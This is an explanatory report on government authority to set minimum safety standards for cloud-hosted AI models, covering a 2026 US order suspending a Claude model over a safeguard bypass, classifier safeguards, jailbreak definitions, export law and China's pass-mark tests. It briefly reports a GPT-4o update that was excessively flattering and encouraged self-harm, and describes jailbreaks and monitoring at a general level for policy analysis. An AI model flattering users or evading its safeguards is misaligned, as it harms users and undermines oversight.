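# Government authority to set minimum safety requirements for AI models offered through cloud platforms

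## What it means to set a minimum standard for a model in the cloud

Most people use advanced AI models over the internet rather than running their own copies. A model offered this way is called a hosted model, and it runs on servers that belong to its developer (the company that trained it) or to a cloud host such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Because a company controls the machines that handle every request, a government that wants the model to be safer has a company to instruct. It could, for example, require the model to reach a certain score on a test of resistance to misuse before anyone sells access to it.

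It is not clear whether any government has the legal power to set a minimum safety standard for AI models offered through cloud platforms. The question became pressing on 12 June 2026, when Anthropic switched off two of its Claude models for every customer. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) attributes the shutdown to a US export control order, apparently issued over a way to bypass one model's safeguards. Whether a government may forbid a model is a separate question from whether it may set the standard a model must meet, and from whether anyone can measure that standard.

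### A request and its answer

Suppose a user asks Claude Fable 5, one of the two models, to look for flaws in a piece of software. The request goes to a data centre that holds the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone with the weights can run a copy of the model, but the user receives only its answers.

Safeguards are the measures that stop a model from helping with harmful requests. Some are in the model's weights, because developers train models to refuse. Others are classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests or answers and block those they judge harmful. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's researchers built such checks against questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A classifier that needs little computing power checks all traffic. It sends anything suspicious, about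 a tenth of exchanges in one version, to a more accurate classifier that needs more computing power. The second classifier reads the answer alongside the question, because an answer can look innocent on its own. In the final version, the first check is a small formula applied to the model's internal activity while it writes, so only a company that runs the model can add it.

If Fable 5's classifiers block a request, the user gets a notice and a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The exchange is logged whether or not the request is blocked. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* sets the normal storage period at 30 days. It explains that the company wants logs because some attackers send hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, and checking one exchange at a time will miss the pattern.

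A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one or a few specific behaviours, while a universal jailbreak works for a wide range of harmful requests. Definitions of "universal" differ slightly. Cunningham and colleagues call a jailbreak universal if it consistently succeeds on a majority of the test questions in one field. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, bases the distinction on whether the same added text works across many requests, possibly in unrelated fields. Its example is "Do Anything Now", a prompt from ChatGPT's early days that worked on almost any subject. A law that used the word "universal" would have to choose between these definitions.

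The number of reported jailbreaks also depends on how cautious the developer is. As a safety margin, Anthropic sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, and it made that margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Anyone who gets one of those requests answered has technically jailbroken the model. A developer that blocks more can therefore expect more reports of jailbreaks, many of them trivial, and a regulator that simply counted reports would penalise cautious developers.

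No developer can guarantee that nobody will jailbreak its model. According to the International AI Safety Report (2025), sophisticated attackers succeed about half the time when they have ten attempts, and both Anthropic and CNAS doubt that full resistance is possible. Any minimum standard therefore has to allow some failures, and the debate is over which ones and how many.

### Who can change, test or switch off the model

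The simplest arrangement is the developer's own service, such as Anthropic's Claude apps. The developer operates the model, the safeguards and the logs, and can change any of them quickly. Within three weeks of the June order, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. A developer can also withdraw a release. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI returned to an earlier version of GPT-4o in 2025 after outside testers found the update excessively flattering and apt to encourage self-harm. Outsiders can test a service like this by sending it prompts, but they can examine the system behind the answers only if the developer lets them. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department body that tests AI models, examined Fable 5's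 safeguards before and after the repair.

Many businesses buy a developer's model through a cloud company, and the company that bills them may not be the one that runs the model. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells Anthropic's Claude in two ways. On Amazon Bedrock, AWS copies the developer's software into accounts that AWS owns and operates. According to AWS's *Data protection* page, developers cannot access those accounts, so they cannot see the logs or customers' prompts. On Claude Platform on AWS, AWS handles login and billing while Anthropic runs the model. Microsoft's version is similar to the second. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*, Anthropic operates the whole service, running some models on Microsoft's machines and the rest, including Fable 5 and the other Fable models, on its own.

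When the host runs the model, as on Bedrock, the developer presumably has to deliver a new version to change a safeguard, and has to ask the host to switch the model off. The host can switch it off without the developer, and can also cut off a single customer. The return of Fable 5 gives some sense of the extra step. Anthropic set a date of 1 July for its own services, but promised the model on the three big clouds only "as quickly as possible".

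Developers make up for some of this lost control through contracts. Anthropic's *Covered Models* page sets safety conditions for the company's most capable models on every cloud that sells them. Prompts and answers are stored for at least 30 days by default, and classifiers check all traffic in real time, even for customers Anthropic exempts from storage. The cloud providers do much of the enforcement. Google Cloud uses its own abuse monitoring to hold customers to Anthropic's terms. According to AWS's *Data retention* page in June 2026, Bedrock would reject customers' requests to Fable 5 unless they agreed to share their prompts with Anthropic.

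By November, that last condition no longer applied. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* page, AWS was storing Fable 5 traffic for up to 30 days, reserving the right to have its staff review flagged exchanges, and sharing none of it with the developer. Monitoring for misuse had moved from the developer to AWS, though the model was the same. On Bedrock, a law requiring the developer to monitor use would therefore apply to a company that cannot see the logs.

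The remaining arrangement is the openly downloadable model, often called an open-weight model. Its developer publishes the weights, and anyone with enough computing power, including power rented from a cloud host, can run a copy. The person who runs the copy decides whether it has any classifiers. Casper and colleagues write that these users can trivially disable outside filters and, with enough further training, can also undo the refusals built into the weights. Anyone can test a downloadable model more thoroughly than a hosted one, but the result applies only to the copy tested, with the safeguards it had at the time.

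A cloud host can stop renting machines to a customer who runs a copy of an open model, but it cannot reach copies running elsewhere. OpenAI could withdraw its GPT-4o update, but it had no way to recall gpt-oss-120b, an open model that users were downloading more than three million times a month. *Guardrails Under Test*, a 2026 article on terrorist misuse of AI, argues that governments can control a closed model because it runs in one place under one operator. Its example of a model they cannot control this way is Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Moonshot offered it as a hosted service from 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. During those eleven days, a government with authority over Moonshot could have had the model withdrawn. After that, it could still have closed Moonshot's own service or ordered a cloud company under its authority to stop serving the model, but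 not much more.

### What a government might require

"Minimum standard" can refer to several different obligations. The lightest is a duty to report. US federal law, for instance, requires online services that learn of apparent child sexual abuse material to report it to a national clearinghouse, and AWS says it may make such reports when it detects that material on Bedrock. A reporting duty informs the authorities but does not require the model to be any safer.

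A duty to have and follow a safety process goes further. California's Senate Bill 53, as quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The developer is accountable for following the framework but largely decides what it requires, since the framework describes the developer's own thresholds and methods of assessing them. Twelve companies had already published safety policies when METR compared them in December 2025, and only two, xAI and Magic, relied heavily on numerical test results.

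An American car manufacturer that learns of a safety defect must tell owners and repair it free of charge. The equivalent for a hosted model would be an order to close a reported jailbreak. Compliance would be fairly easy to check, because the inspector could try the reported technique again. Anthropic's figure of over 99% is this kind of result, but it concerns one known technique, and a model could do that well against it and still be vulnerable to another.

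A pass mark is a numerical test result that a model must reach before anyone may offer it. Cunningham and colleagues did not propose one, but their trials show what one might look like. They gave attackers eight forbidden questions and recorded a serious failure whenever a single attack got the model to answer more than five of them in at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give. A legislature could ban the sale of any model that fails in this way. It would then have to specify who attacks the model and for how long, since a model that withstands ten hours of attacks may not withstand a thousand. A pass mark is the only one of the four obligations under which the state itself decides how safe a model must be, and the only one that cannot work without an agreed measurement.

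### Where an agency's power comes from

An American agency needs legal authority for any of these demands, and the source of that authority limits what it can ask. The usual source is a statute, in which Congress gives the agency a task and certain powers. Under the statute, the agency may write rules that fill in the detail and bind everyone they cover. If the statute lets the agency require licences, it can attach conditions that bind only the licence holder. Some statutes also allow emergency orders, which the agency can issue quickly and with little procedure, but only against the kind of threat Congress described. A government that buys access to a model can also insist on safety terms in the contract, as any large customer can, but those terms bind only the company that signs.

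An agency with power to forbid a model may not have the milder power to tell the developer how safe to make it. In February 2026, the US Supreme Court rejected a similar inference from stronger powers to a milder one in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*. The case concerned a 1977 emergency statute that lets the President "regulate" or "prohibit" imports, among other things, in response to a foreign threat. The government defended its tariffs partly by arguing that a tariff lies between compelling a transaction and prohibiting it, so a statute that allows both extremes must allow what lies between. The Court answered that tariffs were "different in kind, not degree" from the powers the statute lists, and that Congress would have named tariffs if it had meant to authorize them.

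The analogy is loose because the case was about taxation, which the Constitution gives to Congress, and a safety standard is not a tax. The US Supreme Court quoted a dictionary meaning of "regulate" that includes subjecting something to governing principles or laws, which fits a safety standard better than a tariff. The Court's way of reading the statute still applies. It looked for the particular power in the statute's words and would not infer it from a harsher power. Three of the six justices in the majority also required clear authorisation from Congress whenever a President claims a power of such consequence. The other three thought ordinary reading was enough.

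A standard also differs from a ban in practice, because it has to specify in advance what will count as sufficient for every developer, while an official can quickly decide to ban a single product. Licences and bargaining blur this distinction somewhat, since an agency can set conditions for granting permission or negotiate over lifting a ban. The June order ended in roughly that way, with a new classifier, a government test of it and then the removal of the controls. Anthropic learned what satisfied the government on that occasion, but its competitors had no published requirement to meet. On the day of the order, Anthropic had said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process with clear technical grounds. When the controls were lifted, it said that governments still had "no agreed-upon standard for when to act".

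## 2009 to 2025: American export law, cloud access and the first rules for cloud operators

The Commerce Department based its June 2026 order to Anthropic on export control law, which developed to control goods and know-how leaving the country. From 2009 the department had told cloud companies that letting foreigners use an American computer over the internet was not in itself an export. Between 2021 and 2025 the government tried other ways of regulating cloud hosts and AI developers, few of which lasted. It proposed that hosts identify their foreign customers, ordered developers to report safety tests, and attached security conditions to exports of advanced chips and model weights.

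### What counts as an export

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs American export controls on products with both civilian and military uses. Its rules, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), apply to "items", which can be physical goods, software or technology. Broadly, the EAR cover any item that is in or comes from the United States, as well as some foreign products made with American technology. They exclude items that another department alone controls, such as weapons under the State Department's arms rules. They also exclude most software that anyone may freely obtain, so they generally do not cover the weights of an openly downloadable model.

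Many items subject to the EAR need no licence. BIS keeps a list of the sensitive ones and gives each a code, the Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). Certain encryption software, for example, has the code 5D002. An exporter looks up the code and considers the destination, the customer and the intended use. If the combination requires a licence, BIS may refuse it or grant it, with or without conditions.

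BIS can also require a single company to get a licence by sending it an is-informed letter. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes this as a confidential written notice that the company now needs a licence to export something. The letter takes effect without a public rule. In August 2022, BIS used such letters to stop Nvidia and AMD from selling their best AI chips to China without a licence, and it published general rules for those chips two months later.

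In this law, "technology" means information needed to develop, produce or use a product, so a blueprint is technology but the machine built from it is not. Technology can count as exported without leaving the country. If a company in California shows a controlled blueprint to an engineer who is a Chinese citizen without permanent residence in the United States, the law treats this as an export to China, known as a deemed export. The concept covers technology and source code (the version of a program that programmers write and read), but not object code (the version that a computer runs).

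A deemed export requires a "release". The current definition, BIS's *§ 734.15 Release*, covers a foreign person's inspection of an item if it reveals technology or source code, and spoken or written exchanges of such information. Showing a foreign engineer the blueprint of a car is therefore a release, but letting the engineer drive the car is not, unless the drive reveals how to build it. Lawyers disagree about whether sending a question to an AI model is more like seeing the blueprint or driving the car.

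### Three advisory opinions and a new definition

In October 2008, a company asked BIS how the EAR applied to renting out computing power over the internet. BIS (2009) replied in an advisory opinion, a letter in which the agency interprets its rules for one set of facts. It concluded that providing computing capacity was a service outside the EAR, because the provider was "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". The provider therefore had no duty to ask about a customer's nationality. Sending controlled software, or unpublished manuals on how to use the service, to the customer would still be an export.

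The company also asked whether it was responsible when customers took the results of their calculations abroad. BIS answered that the customer, who gets the main benefit, was the principal party to any such export. The law firm Nixon Peabody (2011) observed in a client alert that this put the burden of compliance on users of cloud services. But when the customer is foreign, the reasoning seems to leave nobody responsible for compliance. BIS said that a customer abroad could not be the exporter, because the EAR define an exporter as someone in the United States. It also said that the provider was not the exporter unless it acted as the customer's agent.

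BIS kept one power over the service itself. An American company needs a licence for any service it knows will directly assist missile projects in certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons anywhere. This applies even when the service involves no item subject to the EAR, and "knowledge" includes awareness that such assistance is highly probable. A cloud host that learned a customer was designing a nerve agent on its machines would have to stop serving the customer or obtain a licence. But the restriction depends on what the host knows about a particular customer, and it does not require the host to make its service harder to misuse.

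BIS issued the second opinion, listed in its *Advisory Opinions* as "Cloud Computing and Deemed Exports", in January 2011. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2013), BIS decided that a cloud company needs no deemed export licence for foreign administrators who maintain its systems inside the United States, because a provider that is not exporting its customers' data cannot be making a deemed export of it to its own employees. The firm also warned that the opinion gave only BIS's position, and that the Treasury Department, which administers economic sanctions, could still forbid cloud services to embargoed countries or blocked persons.

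The third opinion, BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), is the closest to the case of a hosted model. It considers customers who use a program on a server without downloading it. A foreign user sends data to an American server, where the program processes it and sends back the results. BIS saw no export of software, and so no basis for requiring a licence, even when the user was a foreign government and the program was encryption software that would have needed a licence for direct delivery. BIS added that "there may be export of technology in this context", but did not explain when.

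BIS treated a server abroad in a similar way. Placing the encryption software on the foreign server was an export, which an existing exception allowed for most countries, but a foreign government's later use of the software there was not another export. The equivalent for a hosted model would be to control the transfer of the weights to a foreign data centre but not the later questions and answers. The AI Diffusion Rule took roughly that approach in 2025.

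The lawyer DeButts (2014) thought the third opinion completed the explanation of how software companies could lawfully serve foreign customers from the cloud. Export Law Blog's *Once More Unto the Breach* (2011), written after the second opinion, had found BIS's reasoning hard to reconcile with ordinary export concepts and judged that there was again "no clear victor". The opinions had limited legal weight. A division director signed each one in response to a single company's request, and the first warned that different facts might lead to different obligations. None of the companies had asked about a program that could write working attack code or explain how to make a weapon.

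BIS made some of this thinking binding in 2016. Under the old definition in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), a foreign national's visual inspection of American equipment and facilities could be a release for export. The new rule, published in the Federal Register (2016), redefined "export", "release" and "technology", among other terms, and updated the controls on electronic storage and transmission. An inspection now counts as a release only if it reveals technology or source code. The Harvard Law Review essay recounts BIS's explanation that seeing an item briefly is not necessarily a release and that merely "potential" access to technology is not one. The rule also let companies store encrypted technology and software on servers in most foreign countries without this counting as an export, if only the sender and the intended recipient could decrypt it.

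Cloud companies built their compliance programmes on this position. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that industry relied widely on the three opinions and that BIS still had them on its website in June 2026. The firm also cites the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give BIS power over remote access to controlled items. Its sponsors presumably thought BIS lacked that power, though a bill is weak evidence of what existing law means.

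### What Congress added in 2018

For most of 2001 to 2018, the EAR relied on presidential emergency powers because the older export statute had lapsed. Congress gave the regulations a permanent statutory basis in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). The Act defines an export to include both sending an item out of the country and releasing technology or source code to a foreign person within the country, so deemed exports are now explicitly covered by statute.

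BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) states that ECRA lets the agency list controlled items, forbid unauthorised exports, require licences and take any other lawful action necessary to carry out the Act. ECRA also exempts rules made under it from the usual duty to publish a proposal and invite comments, so BIS can act quickly.

That document, a January 2026 rule on selling mid-range AI chips to China, shows how detailed licensing conditions can become. To have a chance of approval, the seller must certify that the buyer screens its customers and prevents unauthorised remote use, and must list any remote users in China, Russia and six other places. An independent American laboratory must test the chips to confirm they are no more powerful than the rule allows.

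BIS has therefore already made a numerical test by an outside laboratory a condition of a licence. That test, in the chip rule, limits how capable the product may be. A pass mark for resistance to jailbreaks would instead require a minimum level of safety, and BIS would have to explain how a weak safeguard threatens national security or foreign policy, the grounds on which the Act allows controls. The condition would also apply only to exports. A developer that could reliably limit a service to American citizens and permanent residents would need no export licence for it, however easily those users could jailbreak the model.

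ECRA also covers technologies that are not yet on the control list. Section 4817 of Title 50 of the US Code requires the government to identify, through a process involving several departments, "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security. The Commerce Department must then set appropriate controls on them, which it may do by publishing rules or through interim controls. The section's example of an interim control is telling a person that an export needs a licence, which in effect writes the is-informed letter into the statute. In November 2018, BIS asked for public comment on 14 categories of technology that might qualify, including artificial intelligence, but no general control on AI models followed. The section does not specify how much of the identification process must come before an interim control. It allows controls only on exports, re-exports and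 transfers within a foreign country, and it does not make remote use an export.

### Asking cloud hosts to know their customers

Hackers often rent servers in the United States because traffic from an American address attracts less suspicion and they can disappear before investigators arrive. President Trump responded with Executive Order 13984 on 19 January 2021, the last full day of his first term. The order relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 statute the Supreme Court later considered in the tariff case. It told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American companies that rent out computing power to verify the identity of foreign customers and keep records. The rules would also let the department forbid or restrict accounts for particular foreign persons, or for whole countries with a record of such abuse.

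In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that cloud hosts check the identity of anyone who rents enough computing power to train a leading AI model, as banks do with their customers. Hosts would keep records and report high-risk customers to the government, which would adjust the computing threshold as technology changed. Egan and Heim saw an advantage over controls on chip sales, because a cloud host can limit how much computing power each customer gets and suspend access at any time, while a seller cannot take back a chip that has reached the wrong customer.

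President Biden adopted part of this approach weeks later, in Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023. The order directed the Commerce Department to make cloud hosts report when a foreign person used their machines to train a large AI model that could help with malicious cyber activity. In January 2024 the department proposed a single rule covering both this requirement and the 2021 order. Hosts would have to collect each foreign customer's name, address, means of payment and internet addresses, make their foreign resellers do the same, and certify their compliance every year. A host with a good programme for deterring abuse could request an exemption from the identity checks. This exemption was the closest the proposal came to a standard of conduct, and it concerned the host's own practices.

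The department had not issued a final rule by the end of 2025. A final rule would have imposed duties only on dealings with foreigners, because the 1977 Act deals with foreign threats and foreign interests in property. The proposal also focused on training models, so a foreign customer who only sent prompts to somebody else's finished model would not have triggered the training report.

Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues (2024) went further in *Governing Through the Cloud*, arguing that hosts should act as intermediaries between regulators and AI developers. Hosts would protect models and infrastructure from theft, keep records that give officials a view of the industry, verify what customers say about their activities, and act against those who break the rules, for instance by cutting off their access to computing power. They reasoned that training a leading model takes thousands of specialised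 chips, which only a few companies can supply, so a regulator could watch a few hosts instead of searching for every developer.

The obvious objection is that hosts cannot see what their customers do. The company that wrote to BIS in 2008 said that a provider had "no visibility to the actual application run by the customer". It had an interest in saying this, since it was asking BIS to free it from duties under export law, and BIS took the statement as given. Heim and colleagues reply that a host can learn a good deal without reading anyone's data. It has to know how many chips a customer uses and for how long, if only to send a bill. They argue that the host can use this and similar technical information to estimate how much computation a job has used and whether the customer is training a model or running one.

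That answers the objection for rules that depend on the size of a training run, such as a duty to report large ones, but it helps much less with a safety standard. A host that rents out bare machines might know that a customer is running a large model without knowing whether the model refuses to help with weapons. The customer could also divide the work among several clouds or take it abroad, so Heim and colleagues consider international cooperation key. A host that sells access to a finished model is better placed to find out how the model behaves. Amazon, for instance, can review flagged exchanges with Fable 5 on Bedrock. How much a law can require of a host therefore depends on which service it sells.

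### Safety tests and the Defense Production Act

Executive Order 14110 also placed duties directly on developers, under a different statute, the Defense Production Act of 1950. The Act helps the President ensure that industry can meet the needs of national defence, and it lets the government demand information from companies. BIS had long used that power to survey defence suppliers. The order applied it to any company developing, or intending to develop, a "dual-use foundation model", meaning a broadly trained model with tens of billions of parameters that could seriously threaten security or public health. Until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions, companies had to report models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, somewhat more than any known model had used at the time. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

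Companies above the threshold had to report their training plans, how they protected the weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. They also had to describe what they had done to improve those results. Anyone with a very large computing cluster had to report its location and processing power. The order's definition covered dangerous models even if the developer had added safeguards to keep users from reaching the dangerous capabilities. This makes sense for a reporting duty, because safeguards can fail, but it meant that developers could not take a model out of the scheme by improving its safeguards.

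In September 2024, BIS proposed to make the reporting a regular obligation. According to ITPro's *The US government wants big tech to prove how secure its AI*, the agency had run a pilot earlier that year. American companies that were developing such models, or had the computing clusters to do so, would report every quarter. BIS wanted to know in particular whether a model could assist in cyberattacks or make it easier for people without expertise to build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Alan Estevez, who headed BIS, presented the plan as an extension of the agency's industrial surveys.

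Like the surveys, the proposal relied on a power to collect information. BIS could ask for a red-team result, but the proposal set no minimum result and did not forbid the release of a model that did badly. A company whose model gave useful advice on nerve agents in every test would have met its obligation by reporting this accurately. Officials could then have tried persuasion or looked for another statute. Reports from several companies might eventually have helped the government set a minimum standard, especially if the companies had all run the same tests.

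President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. BIS had not completed the reporting rule by then and did not complete it later that year. The revocation did not change the Defense Production Act, so a future President could presumably make the same demand.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

In the Biden administration's last week in office, BIS issued a binding rule under ECRA called the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, commonly known as the AI Diffusion Rule. It required licences to export advanced AI chips to most of the world, with easier terms for close allies and limits on the quantity many other countries could buy.

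The rule also created the first export control on model weights. BIS said it targeted certain advanced "closed-weight" models, whose developers do not publish the weights. The new code, ECCN 4E091, applied to closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* notes that the rule excluded models whose weights anyone could download.

A foreign customer who used a closed model through an American server would have received no weights and, on BIS's earlier reasoning about cloud software, would have needed no licence. Mayer Brown points out that the rule dealt with weights and did not say whether a model as such was technology. The rule would have mattered a great deal to a developer that wanted to run the model in a data centre abroad, because the developer would first have had to send the weights there. It therefore affected hosted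 services indirectly, through the place where the model ran.

According to Akin Gump, BIS attached the diffusion rule's security conditions to riskier destinations where companies would store advanced models or build large clusters of chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* also lists new security requirements for storing advanced chips. Data centre operators that met the government's requirements could obtain a standing authorisation to import chips. If a customer was training a model large enough for the new control, companies had to treat this as a red flag and check whether the finished weights could go to the intended destination without a licence. This was most relevant to hosts, since they rent out the machines used for such training.

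These measures protected weights and chips from theft, diversion and unauthorised use. A government worried about a rival state obtaining a powerful model has good reason to want such protection, but it has little to do with how the model responds to an ordinary paying user. The rule would have allowed a developer that secured its weights to offer the model to the public without a single classifier. The threshold of 10^26 operations measured the computation used to train a model, which is at best a rough guide to its capability and doesn't show how easily someone can jailbreak it.

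Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. On 13 May, the Commerce Department issued a press release announcing the rule's "rescission" and saying that officials would not enforce it. This did not legally end the rule, although many later accounts, including the Harvard Law Review essay, treat it as the end. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, found in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the department had published two versions of the announcement, one saying that it had "announced" a rescission and the other that it had "initiated" one. The department told GAO in January 2026 that it had only begun the rescission process and that the rule remained in the Code of Federal Regulations.

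GAO concluded in May 2026 that the Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect. It also found that the department's refusal to enforce the rule against anyone was itself a rule, which the department should have submitted to Congress before it took effect. The law firm Pillsbury advised exporters to keep checking their transactions against the Diffusion Rule, since the government has five years to bring a case under ECRA and could in theory decide to enforce the rule.

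The formal repeal took another half-year. BIS sent a final rule to the White House for review on 26 February 2026, as Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (2026) reported, but withdrew it on 13 March, according to the same blog's *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). BIS issued the repeal on 19 November 2026 as part of *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule mainly about foreign data centres, and confirmed that it had never enforced the Diffusion Rule. The repeal removed ECCN 4E091, the export code for model weights, and most of the rest of the Diffusion Rule, but kept one licence exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of an older chip control, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The code for model weights was therefore still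 in the regulations, though unenforced, when the Commerce Department wrote to Anthropic in June.

By the end of 2025, the federal government had ordered developers to report their safety tests and later revoked the order. It had proposed identity checks for foreign cloud customers but had not required them, and it had written security conditions for data centres but chose not to enforce them. None of these measures set a minimum standard for how a model had to respond to a harmful request.

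## 2023 to 2026: China's pass marks for generative AI services

Since 2024, a company that offers a chatbot to the Chinese public has had to assess the model against published pass marks and submit the results to the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator. The model must give acceptable answers to at least 90% of one set of questions, refuse at least 95% of a second set, and refuse no more than 5% of a third. The tests deal mainly with political and other unlawful content, and none sets a minimum level of resistance to jailbreaks.

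### From a filing duty to a test

The legal basis is the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other central government bodies issued in July 2023. The measures apply to services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. They cover a hosted model whether people use it through an app or other companies' software calls it through a programming interface. Providers must keep out content that, for example, incites subversion, harms the nation's image or promotes terrorism, and must take effective measures against discrimination.

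The Measures contain no test scores, but Article 17 requires any service with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to complete a security assessment and file with the regulator. The Measures do not define this phrase, but a general-purpose chatbot presumably qualifies, since it can discuss politics with millions of people.

Technical Committee 260 (TC260), the cybersecurity committee of China's national standards body, set the pass marks in February 2024. TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) explains how to carry out the assessment and instructs companies to submit the report when they file. A national standard based on it, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025 with the same three pass rates. Its text, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity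 Technology* (2025), lists companies that take the assessment among the drafters, including Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and MiniMax.

The legal force of the pass marks is not entirely clear. A catalogue entry classes the national standard as "recommended", so it binds companies mainly through the filing process it supports. Only the 90% rate appears in the standard's main requirements. The other two are in an appendix marked "for reference", although a service that misses either of them is non-compliant under that appendix.

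The Measures also require a filing, which they treat separately from a permit. Under the 2024 document, a company that did not meet a requirement could report this, give its reasons and describe how it planned to comply. Neither document obliges the Cyberspace Administration to reject a service that misses a pass mark, so officials have considerable discretion over what to accept.

### How the three tests work

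Both documents list the same 31 risks. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", including incitement to overthrow the socialist system, separatism, terrorism, obscenity and false information. Nine are forms of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as infringing intellectual property, and seven are violations of other people's rights, such as defamation or invasion of privacy. The last two, serious inaccuracy and unhelpfulness, apply to services with higher safety requirements, such as medical information services.

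The company writes its own questions. It needs at least 2,000 for the test of acceptable answers, including at least 50 on each of the 17 political and discrimination risks and at least 20 on each of the other 14 risks. These minimums add up to 1,130 questions, and the company decides how to distribute the remaining 870.

The company also needs two smaller sets of questions. One contains questions the model should refuse, with at least 20 for each of the 17 political and discrimination risks. The other contains questions the model should answer, covering nine subjects about China (including its political system, history, ethnic groups and heroic martyrs) as well as gender, age, occupation and health. The company must update its questions at least once a month. It then draws random samples and counts the results.

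| Test | Smallest question bank | Smallest sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable answers | 2,000 | 1,000 judged by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90% acceptable in each sample |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

An answer is acceptable if it contains none of the 31 risks. People read and judge one sample of answers, and software checks the other using keywords and classifiers. The 2025 standard defines the tested content as the model's output before any further processing, so a company cannot reach 90% by filtering answers before they reach the user. This makes the Chinese test narrower than a test of the whole service, where separate classifiers may catch much of the unacceptable content.

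Suppose a company tests a new chatbot. People accept 940 of its answers to 1,000 questions, and the software accepts 930 in the second sample. The chatbot refuses 291 of the 300 questions it should refuse, or 97%. It passes those two tests but fails the third because it also refuses 24 of the 300 questions it should answer (8%), when the limit is 15 (5%).

The company could train the chatbot to refuse less often, but this might also make it answer more forbidden questions. If it then refused only 282 of the 300 forbidden questions (94%), it would fail the second test instead. Setting a limit on each kind of error stops a company from passing with a model that refuses almost everything.

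Because the samples are small, a model that should fail can pass by luck. One that refuses 6% of all harmless questions would pass on a random sample of 300 about 28% of the time. Neither document limits how often a company may repeat the test.

The company can run the assessment itself or hire an outside agency. If it runs the assessment itself, the 2024 document requires signatures from its legal representative and from the managers responsible for the safety and legal parts. The company must also have a procedure for repeating the assessment after important model updates.

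Training data has its own pass marks. A company may not use a source if more than 5% of its content is illegal or "unhealthy", the regulators' term for undesirable material that may be lawful. The company must also check at least 4,000 randomly chosen training items by hand, and at least 96% of them must be acceptable. It must then check at least 10% of the data with software, and at least 98% of that sample must be acceptable.

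### What a pass measures

The tests mainly measure whether a model follows China's rules on public speech. A company cannot pass them by making its model avoid politics, because the model must answer most questions about China's political system and history. The first test checks whether answers on these subjects are acceptable.

Some of the 31 risks overlap with concerns elsewhere about dangerous misuse. For instance, instructions for a nerve agent could count as endangering national security or people's health. Under the 2024 document, companies were also supposed to watch for AI that could deceive humans or copy itself, and for the use of AI to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. But the document set no test for these dangers, and the 2025 standard omits the passage.

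An average score can hide a rare but serious failure. If 20 of a company's 2,000 questions were about weapons, a sample of 1,000 would contain about ten of them. A model that gave dangerous answers to all ten would lose only one percentage point. The refusal test allows 15 failures in 300, so a model with the same weakness could pass it. A standard for catastrophic misuse would probably need a separate limit for the most dangerous requests.

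The 2025 standard's requirements on jailbreaks are similarly light. Companies must monitor what users type for "adversarial attacks", and the assessor checks for a monitoring system, a method of detecting attacks, and logs. The assessor does not have to attack the model, and the standard sets no maximum success rate for attacks. A company could therefore pass without testing any jailbreaks, though it might include some among its own test questions.

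Little public evidence shows whether the pass marks have made catastrophic misuse less likely. The research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It found published safety results for 31 of them, and only nine had results available by launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The companies may have tested the others privately, and the filing rules would have required such tests for many public services. But outsiders cannot use unpublished reports to compare models or see whether safeguards have improved. Outside tests, such as those CAISI has run on Chinese models, measure different things and cannot isolate the effect of the filing rules.

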